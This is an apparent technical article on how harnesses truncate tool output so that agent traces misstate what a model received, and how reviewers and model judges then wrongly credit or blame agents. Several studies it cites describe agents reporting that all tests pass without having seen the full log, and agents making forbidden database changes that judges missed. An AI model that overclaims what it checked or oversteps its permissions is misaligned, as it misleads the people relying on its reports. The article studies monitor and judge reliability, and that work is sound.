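Langfuse, a service for storing and viewing agent traces, has kept very large inputs and outputs intact and made them available in its interface since July 2026, according to Hassieb (2026) in *Keep large observation content inspectable*. Older traces may be less complete, and the change can't restore text that the application or a tracing library removed before sending the data to Langfuse.

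Hooks are another common source of logs. LangChain limits the tool output it passes to hooks, and its stated reason is to keep the data small. It passes the tool's arguments in full so that a hook can, for example, check the exact text of a file the agent is writing. A log built from these hooks will therefore contain everything the agent wrote to a file but perhaps only part of what it read from one. A log built from Codex hooks can instead contain more of an MCP result than the agent read, because the hook receives the result before the harness shortens it.

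Truncation notices in these records can also mislead. Codex adds its own notice to a telemetry preview that is incomplete. That notice refers to the preview, and the model may have received the whole output.

### The smallest record that would settle the question

When a harness cuts an output by position, the trace needs only the lengths of the two versions, the rule, the ranges kept, a hash of each version and the notice, rather than two full copies. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. The record below is for the 1,000-line log, with a harness that keeps the first and last 5,000 bytes. The hashes are invented and shortened.

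| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Produced length | 35,000 bytes |
| Delivered length | 10,023 bytes |
| Rule applied | First 5,000 and last 5,000 bytes |
| Ranges kept | Bytes 0–4,999 and 30,000–34,999 |
| Hash of produced output | `3b7e…c1` |
| Hash of delivered text | `a04d…9f` |
| Notice as sent | `[25000 bytes omitted]`, with a line break before and after |

The failure on line 500 occupies bytes 17,465 to 17,499, which are in neither range, so the model did not receive that line from this call. A reviewer who has the produced output can establish this without the delivered text. The delivered text alone shows that 25,000 bytes are missing and where they were, but not what they contained.

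The hash of the produced output shows whether a spill file or an archived log matches what the tool originally returned. It is less useful for checking a repeated run of the command, since a single changed timestamp in the output would change the hash. A reviewer can use the hash of the truncated text to check the record itself, by joining the two ranges with the notice between them and hashing the result. If the hashes differ, the harness did something that the record doesn't describe. A check like this would have exposed the old Codex notice that undercounted the omitted lines.

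These measurements depend on where the software takes them. If a build prints 5 MiB and the process buffer keeps 1 MiB, a length measured after the buffer will be 4 MiB too small, and the ranges will refer to positions in the buffered text. Each stage that can remove text therefore needs its own entry. The software should compute the final hash from the text in the request, after the framework's conversions.

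If a second model summarised the output, or the framework turned a structured object into text, the trace has to keep the text the agent received, because ranges of the original output can't describe those changes.

Parts of this record already exist. Inspect's `truncated` field has the two sizes. ToolRegistry, a Python library for managing an agent's tools, adds a header to each shortened result with the original size and, if it saved the full output, an identifier for that output. Saving is off by default, according to ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management*.

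The lengths, rule and ranges take up little space and reveal almost nothing about the content. If the logs behind *TraceLab* had contained them, the researchers could have published them even after removing the text of the tool results, and others could have counted the truncations.

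## How reviewers credit an agent with evidence it never received

A reviewer who finds a fact in a trace often reasons as follows:

1. The agent called the tool.
2. The recorded result of that call contains the fact.
3. So the agent knew the fact.

The conclusion depends on two unstated assumptions: that the harness put the fact in the model's input, and that the model took it in. The first assumption fails when the trace keeps text that the harness removed from that input.

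Even text that reaches the model may have no effect on its work. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 runs of coding agents with memory systems, which add notes from earlier work to the model's input. The agents did not use 51 to 80% of the relevant notes they received, depending on the system. The study covered memory notes rather than command output, but in either case reviewers need separate evidence that an agent received information and that it knew it.

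Reading the trace more carefully does not always help. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, define when a record is sufficient to decide a claim. If $\tau$ is everything that happened in a run, $\phi(\tau)$ is the record of it and $c(\tau)$ is whether the claim is true, the record is sufficient when, for every pair of possible runs,

$$\phi(\tau_1) = \phi(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; c(\tau_1) = c(\tau_2)$$

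Suppose a trace keeps only the output a tool produced, and a reviewer wants to check the claim that the model received line 500 of the 1,000-line test log. The harness delivers the whole log in one run and only the first and last 5,000 bytes in another. If the agent makes the same calls and gives the same answer, the two traces are identical, but the claim is true only of the first run. A reviewer can't tell the runs apart unless the trace also records the harness's version and settings. Zhu and Chang tested their definition on simulated sales rather than truncated outputs, but their software returns "inconclusive" when the record lacks the evidence a claim needs, and that is the right verdict here too.

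### Four wrong verdicts

The mistake a reviewer can make depends on whether the model received the evidence and whether its answer agrees with it.

| | Answer agrees with the evidence | Answer conflicts with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model received the evidence | A well-founded answer looks made up | A careless answer looks excusable, or even correct |
| Model did not receive the evidence | A lucky answer looks well founded, and the agent gets credit for a check it could not have made | An ignorant answer looks careless or dishonest |

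The mistakes in the top row happen when the reviewer's copy lacks text that the model read, and those in the bottom row happen when it includes text that the harness removed.

Suppose a test log records its only failure on line 500 and the number of failures on its last line, but the harness gives the agent only the first 256 lines. The agent then reports that all tests pass. A reviewer with the full log may conclude that the agent overlooked the failure or lied about it, although the agent received neither the failure nor the count. The agent may still be at fault for claiming more than it had seen, especially if it received a truncation notice. The missing count was also a clue that the log was incomplete.

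The verdict changes if the harness keeps the first and last 5,000 bytes of the output. The model still doesn't receive line 500, but it receives the final line, which reports one failure. In this case the agent did ignore evidence, and a reviewer would be wrong to excuse it because the harness removed line 500. A reviewer therefore has to consider every sign of the failure that reached the model, including the exit code if the harness delivered it.

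Suppose the agent fixes the bug and runs the tests again. All of them pass, the harness again delivers only the first 256 lines, and the agent again reports that all tests pass, this time correctly. A reviewer with the whole log will probably credit the agent with confirming the fix, although it read only about a quarter of the output. This mistake is hard to catch because reviewers have no reason to check a report that turns out to be correct.

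An audit in *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that exposes research agents to misleading evidence, covers three runs in which GPT-5.4 gave a false answer that the benchmark had planted. One run ended before the search results had settled the question. In the other two, the agent gave the false answer after search results had refuted it. Only those two runs show the agent disregarding evidence, and that conclusion assumes that the search results in the trace reached the model whole.

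Engineers investigating a failure can also assume that the agent saw evidence it never received. The blog post *Silent Tool Truncation* (tianpan.co) describes a team searching a trace for the step where the agent "ignored" evidence that the framework had removed. The post names no company or incident, so its account serves only as an illustration.

### Judges with more text than the agent

Many reviewers are language models. A model judge reads a trace and returns a verdict on the agent's work. A support scorer, which may be a model or a simple program, checks whether tool results back up each statement in an answer.

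The correct label for an answer depends on the text a scorer checks it against. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of unsupported answers, and for some examples they changed the label by editing only the tool result. They deleted fields from some results, which changed the answer's label from correct to unsupported. They added text to others until the result supported every statement in a previously unsupported answer. A scorer that reads the full tool output can therefore give the right label for that text and the wrong one for the truncated text the agent received.

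*AgentLTL* (2026) uses a mechanical test that counts an answer as grounded if every identifier, file path and number in it appears in some tool output in the trace. If the trace keeps the full output, a file path the agent guessed will pass whenever it occurs in the part the harness removed before the agent read it. The paper checks this test against a model judge that reads the full tool trace. Agreement between the two would not rule out this error, because both compare the answer with the same text.

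The judge in *ToolFailBench* (2026) can label an answer `output_fabrication` if it contains specific values that are missing from the tool's return value, or `result_ignore` if the agent disregarded the result. These labels are reliable only if the judge and the model received the same return value. If the harness truncated the model's copy, the judge can apply `result_ignore` to an agent that never received the text it supposedly disregarded.

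Judges that gather their own evidence can widen the gap between what the judge sees and what the agent saw. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that retrieve documents, read files and inspect the environment the agent worked in. Such a judge could open a spill file that the agent never opened. It would then know more about what the tool returned but could easily overestimate what the agent knew.

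A wrong diagnosis can also lead to the wrong repair. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent reads traces to find the causes of failures and another edits the harness accordingly. If the harness had removed a line and the first agent blamed the miss on careless reading, the second might add an instruction to read more carefully and leave the output limit unchanged. The system tests each edit in the next round and reverts those that don't help, but a failed edit would not reveal the real cause. The paper does not report such a case.

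Some evaluations show the judge what the agent saw. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026), a study of search tools, the judge reads each retrieved document in the format the answering model received. The judge in *Counsel* (2026) receives the information the agent had at each step and nothing from later steps. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a geochemistry study, uses no judge and instead searches the tool results the agent received for the correct value.

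Xu and colleagues go furthest, classifying each memory note as fully delivered, clipped or unknown, and showing the judge only the part that reached the model. When they cannot tell what the model received, they withhold the stored note from the judge. They also withhold labels and confidence scores that exist only in the logs.

Restricting the judge in this way makes sense for questions about the agent's reasoning. A judge assessing the outcome, such as whether the agent changed the right database record, may need evidence that the agent never had. But more evidence does not guarantee better verdicts. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge that read only the transcript missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When it also had the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs, up from none.

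### When the reviewer's copy is shorter

Evaluation software also shortens text to save space, so a reviewer may see less of the text than the agent did. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran customer-service agents through 2,160 simulated conversations. The model judge received at most 600 characters of each tool result, and long transcripts had their middle removed. The judge's prompt nevertheless described the transcript as full.

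The missing text had little effect on this judge's verdicts. When Im gave it the complete text of 120 conversations, its verdict changed in eight. Human annotators had found 11 conversations in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge approved all 11 when it read the shortened text and 10 when it read the full text, so the missing text did not cause most of these mistaken approvals.

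In some runs of the same study, a second model checked each database change before the agent could make it, but this verifier received only the first 800 characters of each message. When one agent tried to make a legitimate change to a customer's order, the verifier rejected it five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status was at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result, past the cutoff. The harness then blocked the change and ended the conversation.

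In another conversation, the verifier's summary grew too long and the software cut it to the last eight messages. That removed the step in which the customer proved their identity, so the verifier rejected valid requests until the agent gave up. In the retail conversations, 59.4% of tool results were longer than 800 characters. Im confirmed the cause in only these two conversations and did not measure how many of the verifier's other mistakes came from missing text. The human annotators' files had a similar truncation fault, which Im found and fixed before annotation began.

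Models that score whether an answer is supported can mistake well-founded details for invented ones. *NEIGHBOR* (2026) compares an expert's scores with a model judge's on 350 answers to questions from local residents. For one question about fees, the reference answer only pointed to a separate pricing policy, while three versions of the tool-using agent gave the actual rates. The expert gave each of these answers 8 for avoiding hallucination, but the judge gave them 2 or 3 and recorded the rates as fabricated. On average, the judge's hallucination scores were 2.29 points lower than the expert's for tool-using agents and 0.68 points lower for models without tools. The judge was therefore somewhat stricter overall, but about 1.6 points of the gap for tool-using agents were specific to answers that used tools.

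A reviewer can also start with the right evidence and lose some of it. In *EVIDENT* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate graphical interfaces, the judges first turn screenshots into a list of evidence and then assess the answer against that list. In one case the list left out visual details that supported the answer, so the judge classed the answer as ungrounded.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026) guards against this kind of false accusation by counting a claim as a hallucination only if the trace does not support it and outside evidence refutes it. Of the claims that would have been flagged as hallucinations without the outside check, 43 to 91% turned out to be true. The outside check does not show where the agent got a true claim. The agent may have read it in text that the trace lacks, learned it in training or guessed.

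Even descriptions of a known fault can conflict about whether the text was cut short for the model or only on the user's screen. tianpan.co discusses a 2025 problem in which 8,000-character tool responses appeared in Claude Code as 700-character snippets. One passage attributes this to a display limit, which would mean the model still received everything. Another says the full response never reached the model. If an agent had missed something at character 5,000, it would have been careless under the first account but not under the second, because it would never have received that text.

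### A withdrawn conclusion about truncation

In September 2026, Arjmandi withdrew a conclusion about truncation, partly because the stored records could not show what the agents had received. The study compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding harnesses with deepagents, which works with models from several companies. An August manuscript had reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5.

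One possible explanation for the extra cost was deepagents' high limit on tool outputs, so Arjmandi ran 12 tasks once with each model with the limit set to 30,000 bytes instead of the default 100,000. Cost and token use did not clearly change, and the share of input that came from the provider's cache stayed at about 48%. The August manuscript concluded that truncation did not explain the extra cost. It proposed instead that deepagents made more model calls over a growing conversation, an explanation that no experiment had tested.

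A later review found that the 48% was an accounting error: the software had added cached tokens to an input total that already included them. In the paper's example, the software recorded a run with 1,000 input tokens, including 900 read from the cache and 50 written to it, as 1,950 tokens, making the cached share 46% instead of 90%. The error pushed the share towards one half in almost every run, so the share's stability was not evidence about truncation.

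The cost comparison was also too imprecise to show whether cost per run rose or fell. The 95% interval for the change ranged from a 19% fall to a 6% rise with Opus, and from a 20% fall to a 53% rise with GPT-5.5. The test also ran on a different day from the main experiment, with fewer runs at once.

The archive held only the 2,000-character previews, so even precise costs would not have settled the question. Arjmandi looked through 7,989 stored results from the main runs and the test and found none longer than 2,000 characters. The lower limit would have cut an output of 90,000 characters but not one of 2,500, yet both left records of the same length.

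The August conclusion was based on the assumption that the agents read less under the lower limit. That may rarely have been true, since at least 90% of the outputs that Kumar and Pandey measured in other coding agents were well under 30,000 bytes. If Arjmandi's tasks produced similar outputs, the agents would have received the same text under both limits almost every time.

The revised paper calls the test inconclusive, so truncation may still explain some of the extra cost. It also corrects the cost ratios to between 1.3 and 1.6 for Opus and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. Arjmandi advises anyone testing an output limit to record each tool call's original output length and whether the limit took effect.

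### How often reviewers make these mistakes

No published study appears to have measured how often reviewers credit agents with evidence they never received, or blame them for ignoring it. The closest is *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, in which Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took runs that model judges had assessed correctly, hid part of each record from the judges and asked them again. The judges no longer gave the correct verdict in 31.0% of cases when the record merged several operations into one, 30.9% when it hid work delegated to another agent, and 20.3% when a marker replaced earlier history.

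Those figures include cases where the judge declined to decide. With merged operations, judges that answered directly gave a wrong verdict 15.8% of the time and almost never declined. Judges that first had to identify their evidence were wrong 10.6% of the time and gave no usable verdict in another 24.0%. Restoring the hidden text corrected 85.5% of all failures. In a follow-up with two models, asking again without restoring anything corrected 22 to 33% of failures, so some of them were due to inconsistency.

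These rates don't transfer to reviewers who credit an agent with evidence it never saw, because Sheshanarayana and Goli gave the judge less text than the original record, while these reviewers have more text than the agent did. The reasons to take that mistake seriously are the logic of identical traces and that some common records keep the output as it was before truncation. The truncations Kumar and Pandey counted are not examples of the mistake, because those runs stored the shortened outputs, so a reviewer could not credit the agent with the missing text.

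A method in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) could supply the missing rate. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and compared a judge's verdicts on each faulty run and its original. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the customer's request and that reply flagged 34 to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, and flagged the original runs just as often because the text it read was identical. Anyone who looked only at the faulty runs would have credited the judge with detecting faults it never saw.

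The same design would work for reviewers of truncated runs. In both runs of a pair, the tool would produce the same output and the agent would give the same answer, but the harness would deliver the decisive line in one run and remove it in the other. The reviewer would say whether the agent had received the evidence. The error rate would be the share of "yes" answers for runs without the line. A reviewer who saw only the tool's full output would have no basis for telling the two runs apart.

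## How to establish what the model received

Even when a trace keeps only the tool's full output, a reviewer can often find other evidence of what reached the model. The table lists five methods, from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request sent to the model | A log of the request | The exact text the harness sent | What the tool produced before a cut |
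| Replay the harness's cutting code | The full output, and the harness's version and settings | The text that the rule would deliver | Changes made by other parts of the harness |
| Search the delivered text | A trace that keeps it | Whether a particular fact was there | Whether the tool had returned a missing fact |
| Compare token counts | Counts for each request | Roughly how much text arrived | Which part arrived |
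| Test with marked strings | A working copy of the harness | Which parts of a long output the harness keeps now | What happened in a past run |

### Read the request

A copy of the request is the best evidence of what the model received, but logging usually has to be on before the run starts. Anthropic documents two modes for Claude Code's `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` setting. In file mode, Claude Code writes each request to disk in full. In inline mode, it puts the request in a log event and truncates it, by default at 60 KB.

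That is about 15,000 tokens. The median step in the *TraceLab* sessions re-read about 119,000 tokens, so an inline copy would hold about an eighth of such a request. If truncation keeps the beginning of the request, the newest tool result will probably be missing. The event includes a `body_truncated` flag and the original length.

The reviewer also has to pick the right request, because Claude Code logs every attempt separately and a retry can have different contents. Since version 2.1.274, an identifier has linked each response to the request that produced it. For a question about the agent's final answer, the right request is the one that produced that answer, because compaction may have removed a line that was in earlier requests.

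The `query_source` field identifies the part of the program that made the request. This matters when an agent delegates work to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. The subagent may read a whole log and return two sentences, so a log line in the subagent's request is not evidence that the main agent received it.

A fault in the harness could also affect its log. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a monitor that collects its data in the operating system's kernel instead. The monitor decompresses the captured traffic and reassembles it into complete requests and responses.

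Neither kind of copy shows what the provider adds after the request arrives. For example, Anthropic's web search runs on Anthropic's servers, so the request that leads to a search cannot contain the search results.

### Replay the cut

If the full output was saved but the request was not, a reviewer can run the harness's truncation code on the saved output. Sehgal and colleagues did this with 864 tool results from 31 runs, using both the original fixed-length cut and their version that removes whole rows. A replay doesn't call a model, so it takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

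It can also find damage that a spot check would miss. The original cut left invalid JSON in half of the calls that listed processes, but it affected only 2.5% of all calls. At that rate, a reviewer who opened 50 results at random would have a 28% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

A reviewer can reconstruct what the model received by running the stored output through the harness's truncation code. The code's version and settings have to match those of the run, and the stored output must come from before truncation. If the harness applies two limits in turn, as Codex CLI does, the replay must apply both. If the delivered text survives for some calls, the reviewer can compare it with the replayed version. If the two match for several outputs of different lengths, that is good evidence that the replay is right for the others. The replay will still miss changes made outside the truncation code,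 such as a hook that rewrote a result or a framework that dropped a field.

### Search the delivered text

Once the reviewer has the delivered text, they can search it for the fact the verdict depends on. The search should cover every tool result before the answer, because an agent that did not receive line 500 of a test log from the first command may have found it later with `grep`. The search should exclude the agent's own commands and messages, since a file path there may be a guess.

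A useful search term is unlikely to appear by chance. Almost any test log still contains the digit 3 after the harness truncates it, but "3 failed" or the name of the failing test is much more specific.

A search of the request file can miss text that is there because the formatting differs. JSON writes a line break as `\n` and a quotation mark as `\"`, so a passage copied from a terminal may not match the same passage in the file. A number can also fail to match if only one copy has a thousands separator.

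If the reviewer is an agent, its own search results may be incomplete too. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a reviewing agent that queries the trace through tools with size limits. When a response is too long, the tool returns a head-and-tail excerpt with the original length and a truncation marker, and the agent can request the omitted text by character position. Without the marker, the agent could find no match for a fact in the excerpt and take that as proof that the model never received it.

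### Estimate from token counts

Token counts can help when none of the text survives. Because each request repeats the conversation so far, the size of a new tool result is roughly

$$r_t \approx C_{t+1} - C_t - o_t$$

where $C_t$ is the total input at call *t* and $o_t$ is the model's output from that call.

For example, Sehgal and colleagues' harness cut a 33,370-character container listing to 6,000 characters. At four characters per token, the whole listing would add about 8,300 tokens to the next input, and the cut version about 1,500. If the input was 20,000 tokens when the model asked for the listing, and the model wrote 300 tokens, the next input should be about 28,600 tokens with the whole listing or 21,800 with the cut version.

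This difference is large enough to detect even with a poor estimate of token size. Lists of numbers and identifiers often have fewer characters per token, but even at 2.5 characters per token, the whole listing would have about 13,300 tokens and the cut version about 2,400. A small cut is much harder to detect. Shortening a 35,000-character log to 30,000 characters lowers the estimate from 8,750 tokens to 7,500, and the uncertainty in characters per token could easily account for that.

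The token count also can't show which part of the output the model received, because the first 6,000 characters and the last 6,000 add about the same number of tokens. Other changes to the input can distort the calculation too. Two tool calls in the same turn both add their results, the harness may insert reminders, and compaction can shrink the input.

The most likely mistake involves cached tokens. Anthropic's input count excludes tokens that the provider reads from or writes to its cache. Arjmandi found that the counts from OpenAI's Codex SDK (its software kit for developers) and from LangChain include them. Here is the same 28,600-token request under both conventions, with the previous 20,000 tokens in the cache:

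| Field | Cached tokens excluded (Claude Code) | Cached tokens included (Codex SDK) |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 0 | 28,600 |
| Read from cache | 20,000 | 20,000, already counted above |
| Written to cache | 8,600 | none |
| Total input | 28,600 | 28,600 |

A reviewer who looks only at the first field of the Claude Code record could conclude that no tool result arrived. This is realistic, since Arjmandi found almost no uncached input when Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's own harness. The opposite mistake is to add the cached tokens to the Codex count, which gives 48,600. A reviewer can't tell from the model's name which convention applies, because in Arjmandi's study the same Claude model's counts excluded cached tokens in Anthropic's harness but included them through LangChain.

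The method needs a count for each request, because a session total doesn't show how much a single result contributed. Some runs leave no count. In Arjmandi's main experiment, 58 of the 357 attempts with Claude ended without a usage record.

Claude Code also logs `tool_result_size_bytes`, which Anthropic defines as the size of the tool result. The definition doesn't specify whether Claude Code measures the size before or after any shortening, but token counts can help determine this. If the field is 33,370 and the next input grows by only 1,500 tokens beyond the model's own output, Claude Code measured the result before shortening it.

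### Test the harness with marked strings

A marked-string test shows how a harness treats long outputs in general. It works best with the same version, settings, model and tool as the disputed run:

1. Write a script that prints 1,000 lines of 35 bytes, with a different random string of eight characters on lines 1, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000.
2. Have the agent run the script in a new session. Keep the strings out of the prompt and the command, or the agent can copy them from there.
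3. Ask the agent to list every marked string in the output without calling another tool.

The strings it can list depend on the rule:

| Rule | Lines whose strings the agent receives |
|---|---|
| First 256 lines or 10 KiB | 1 and 250 |
| First and last 5,000 bytes | 1 and 1,000 |
| Last 5,000 characters | 1,000 |
| Up to 100,000 characters | all five |

A single string on line 500 would detect each of the first three rules but could not distinguish between them.

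If the model lists a string correctly, it almost certainly received that string, because the chance of guessing eight random hexadecimal characters is about one in 4.3 billion. A missing string is weaker evidence of truncation, because the model may have received it and not listed it. A short version of the script, with output well below any likely limit, shows whether the model follows the instructions. If the limit is adjustable, the reviewer can also raise it and repeat the long test. Strings that appear only with the higher limit were probably cut by the lower one.

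The result may not apply to other tools in the same harness. A web tool may select passages or have another model summarise the page, which can remove a string from any position. A harness that saves long outputs to a spill file also needs a second test of whether the agent chooses to open the file.

### An audit of 11,007 simulator calls

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues combined several of these methods in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* to find out why some models gave fewer correct answers when a tool's output arrived as a file instead of in the tool result. Their agents answered multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator. PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could reconstruct everything an agent had computed, including parts of a report that the agent never opened.

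They reran the simulation for each of the 200 questions in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* and kept the 158 for which the simulator's value matched the official answer and no other option. Of the 42 they removed, 17 had numerically unstable values and nine lacked units. In most of the numeric questions, the wrong options differ from the right one only in the last digit, so an agent has to compute the answer rather than estimate it.

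The main comparison was between two ways of delivering the simulator's report. With inline delivery, the tool result contained the report, cut to its first and last 50,000 characters if it was longer than 100,000. With a table of contents, the tool result listed the report's sections and their starting lines, and the agent had to open the file to read them. Under either method, an agent could also have the simulator write selected values to a second file, with more digits than in the report.

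The researchers rebuilt each input file as it was when the agent ran it, then repeated all 11,007 simulator calls. For 5,009 runs they could compare the repeated output with a stored report. The two were identical in 4,971 cases, and in the other 38 only the order of the lines differed.

For the 137 questions with numeric answers, they then asked three things about each run:

- Build: did any of the agent's simulations print the correct value?
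- Exposure: if so, was the value in a tool result that the agent received?
- Closure: if the agent received the value, did it choose the correct option?

No person or model had to judge these questions, because a program could search the simulator's output and the tool results for the value. The three rates combine as

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times s \times c + u$$

where *p* is the share of runs that computed the value, *s* is the share of those in which the agent received it, and *c* is the share of those in which it answered correctly. The last term, *u*, is the share of all runs in which the agent answered correctly without having received the value, for example by guessing or choosing the nearest option.

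For GPT-5.2, the rates were:

| | Inline | Table of contents |
|---|---|---|
| Computed the value (*p*) | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Received it, if computed (*s*) | 96.6% | 90.7% |
| Answered correctly, if received (*c*) | 95.3% | 82.4% |
| Product of the three | 59.8% | 46.7% |

The product fell by 13.1 points, but accuracy on the same questions fell by only 11.4. Correct answers given without the value must therefore have risen by 1.7 points, which hid part of the loss.

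The model ran suitable simulations almost as often as before. The researchers attribute 7.7 of the 11.4 points lost to closure, where the model received the correct value and still chose a wrong option, and 2.5 to exposure. For GPT-5.1, the two stages contributed about equally.

### Answers from the wrong file

With a table of contents, the GPT models often did not open the report. GPT-5.4 left it unopened in 42% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.2 in 60%, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In most of their runs, the GPT models read the second file, which they had asked the simulator to write.

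In one example, the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was one of the options. GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in its own file and chose 2.750, dropping the last digits instead of rounding. In runs where the value rounded to the correct option but matched a wrong one if cut short, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27 and Sonnet in one of 35.

These figures come from complete runs, in which the agents' instructions also differed slightly. The inline version discouraged further reading, while the table-of-contents version required it. To isolate the effect of delivery, Zhang and colleagues took GPT-5.2's inline runs on 131 numeric questions and stopped each one at its first successful simulation. They then continued each run from that point three times with the report inline and three times with the table of contents. Both versions had the same system prompt and files, and neither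 allowed another simulation.

GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 280 of 393 continuations with the report inline and 243 of 393 with the table of contents, a loss of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). The loss was just as large on the 115 reports short enough to fit inline in full, so truncation of the inline reports does not explain the loss.

The researchers then told the agents that the report was the authoritative source and that they should not answer from their own files. With this instruction, GPT-5.2 opened the report in every run and answered correctly in 98.8% of the runs in which it received the value. Its accuracy on all 158 questions returned to about the inline level. GPT-5.1 improved by about eight points but stayed about five below its inline accuracy. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6%, about eight points above its results with either form of delivery.

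An instruction to round correctly did not help. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 still left the report unopened about as often, and still chose the truncated value in roughly seven of ten cases where it led to a wrong option. The choice of file therefore seems to be the main problem. However, GPT-5.2 gained only 3.5 points over a new table-of-contents run, and there was only one such run to compare against. The evidence that the instruction changed what the agents read is much stronger than the evidence for how much accuracy it restored.

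Final accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem in GPT-5.4. The table of contents made almost no difference to the score across all its runs, although the model often ignored the report. The model happened to compute the correct value more often in those runs, which offset the loss at the later stages.

### Why the earlier explanation was wrong

In July 2026, several of the same researchers had explained the loss differently. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* reported that a table of contents reduced accuracy for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but not for GPT-5.4 or the Claude models. It concluded that the weaker models could not reliably navigate the simulator's output, and advised developers to deliver output in a form that suits the model's ability.

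The audit found little sign of agents getting lost, although that explanation fits the final scores. The researchers read 30 runs in which GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 answered incorrectly after getting the same question right inline. Only one involved the wrong section of the report. In 14 of the 17 cases where GPT-5.1 had computed the correct value but never received it, the model had not opened the report. GPT-5.4, which the July paper had credited with navigating the output well, skipped the report in four runs out of ten.

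A developer who believed the first explanation might build a better index or pay for a stronger model, when a few sentences naming the right file would have helped more. Navigation did appear to be a problem for Gemini 3 Flash. It used all 24 of its steps without reaching an answer on 80 of the 158 questions with the table of contents, compared with 33 inline.

In the original table-of-contents runs, a fault in the harness left the index empty whenever a report exceeded 100,000 characters. The researchers replaced the results for the 33 affected questions with those from a separate run. A reviewer who assumed that every agent had received an index would have wrongly blamed some of them for not using it.

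### What a match does not prove

A program that searches for a number can find it in the wrong place. A pH of 2.751 might belong to another step of the simulation, and the program would then wrongly record that the agent had seen the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the automatic labels with their own reading of 58 numeric runs, and the two agreed in 52. In five of the six disagreements, the program had matched a number from a different step or solution. In the sixth, it missed a value that the agent had received as a logarithm.

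The losses remained when the analysis was repeated on 93 questions whose answer appeared only once in the reference report. Chance matches are therefore unlikely to explain the main result, although they could still produce a wrong verdict on a single run. The 58 runs were not a random sample, so the agreement rate may differ elsewhere.

Exposure also doesn't show that the agent used the text, although the answer sometimes contains a clue to its source. When the questions asked for a number instead of offering options, GPT-5.4 skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions, and 87 of those answers had more digits than the report prints. The model must have taken those 87 answers from somewhere else, and it had read a file of its own in all 97 runs.

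Most command logs offer no such clue, but a reviewer can continue the run from just before the disputed result, several times with the decisive line and several times without it. If the answers are much the same, the line probably had little influence, even if the model received it. Testing one run this way takes many repetitions, because a model can give different answers to identical input. It also requires the saved files and conversation from that point, which an ordinary trace may not include.

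## What lost output does to an agent's work

Continuing one run with and without a disputed line can show whether that line mattered in that run. Measuring how truncation affects an agent's work in general requires repeating the comparison over many runs and changing only the truncation. Sehgal and colleagues did this with their agent for Linux kernel recordings, using faults they had introduced on purpose.

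### Loss by position

Before the experiment, the researchers had evaluated the agent over 720 runs, in which the harness cut about a third of the tool results even though the context window was nearly empty. The losses were uneven. One kind of result contained a list of processes that had started during the recording, followed by a list of containers that were already running when it began. Across 742 calls with cut results, the list of new processes reached the model 99.3% of the time and the list of running containers 4.7% of the time.

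The cause was the order of the text. The harness wrote the fields of a JSON result in the same order every time, then kept the beginning up to a fixed length. Here is an invented result of 153 characters:

```
{"started":[{"name":"job-1","pid":901},{"name":"job-2","pid":902},{"name":"job-3","pid":903}],"running":[{"name":"web","pid":12},{"name":"db","pid":15}]}
```

With a limit of 80 characters, the model receives this:

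```
{"started":[{"name":"job-1","pid":901},{"name":"job-2","pid":902},{"name":"job-3
```

The agent gets two complete records and part of a third, with no sign that a `running` list exists. The next call may return different processes, but `running` still comes last, so truncation removes it again.

If a field is $\ell_k$ characters long and $s_k$ characters come before it, a cut at $L$ characters delivers this share of it:

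$$d_k = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{L - s_k}{\ell_k}\right)\right)$$

In the example, 94 characters come before `running`, so none of it arrives. The `started` field has 92 characters after the opening bracket, and 79 of them (86%) arrive. The formula includes the length of everything before a field but not the field's importance, so a recording with many new processes is more likely to lose its running containers.

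### Cutting by whole rows

The repaired harness removes complete records instead of characters. Under the same 80-character limit, such a rule could deliver one record from each list:

```
{"started":[{"name":"job-1","pid":901}],"running":[{"name":"web","pid":12}]}
```

This version has 76 characters and is valid JSON. It now shows that both lists exist, but it still omits `job-2`, `job-3` and `db`. If the fault is in `db`, the evidence is lost here too.

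Sehgal and colleagues replayed 864 stored results and found nearly all the damage in tools with long outputs. The fixed-length cut broke half of the process listings and 43% of the outputs from the agent's own analyses, but only 1% of short summaries. The overall rate of 2.5% is far below the third of results cut in the 720 runs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even for one harness, the rate seems to depend heavily on which tools the agent calls.

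In the replayed listing from the 21-container deployment, truncation removed every record of a running container. A CPU limit was slowing down one of the deployment's services. That service had been running since before the recording began, so the model received none of the records that would have identified it.

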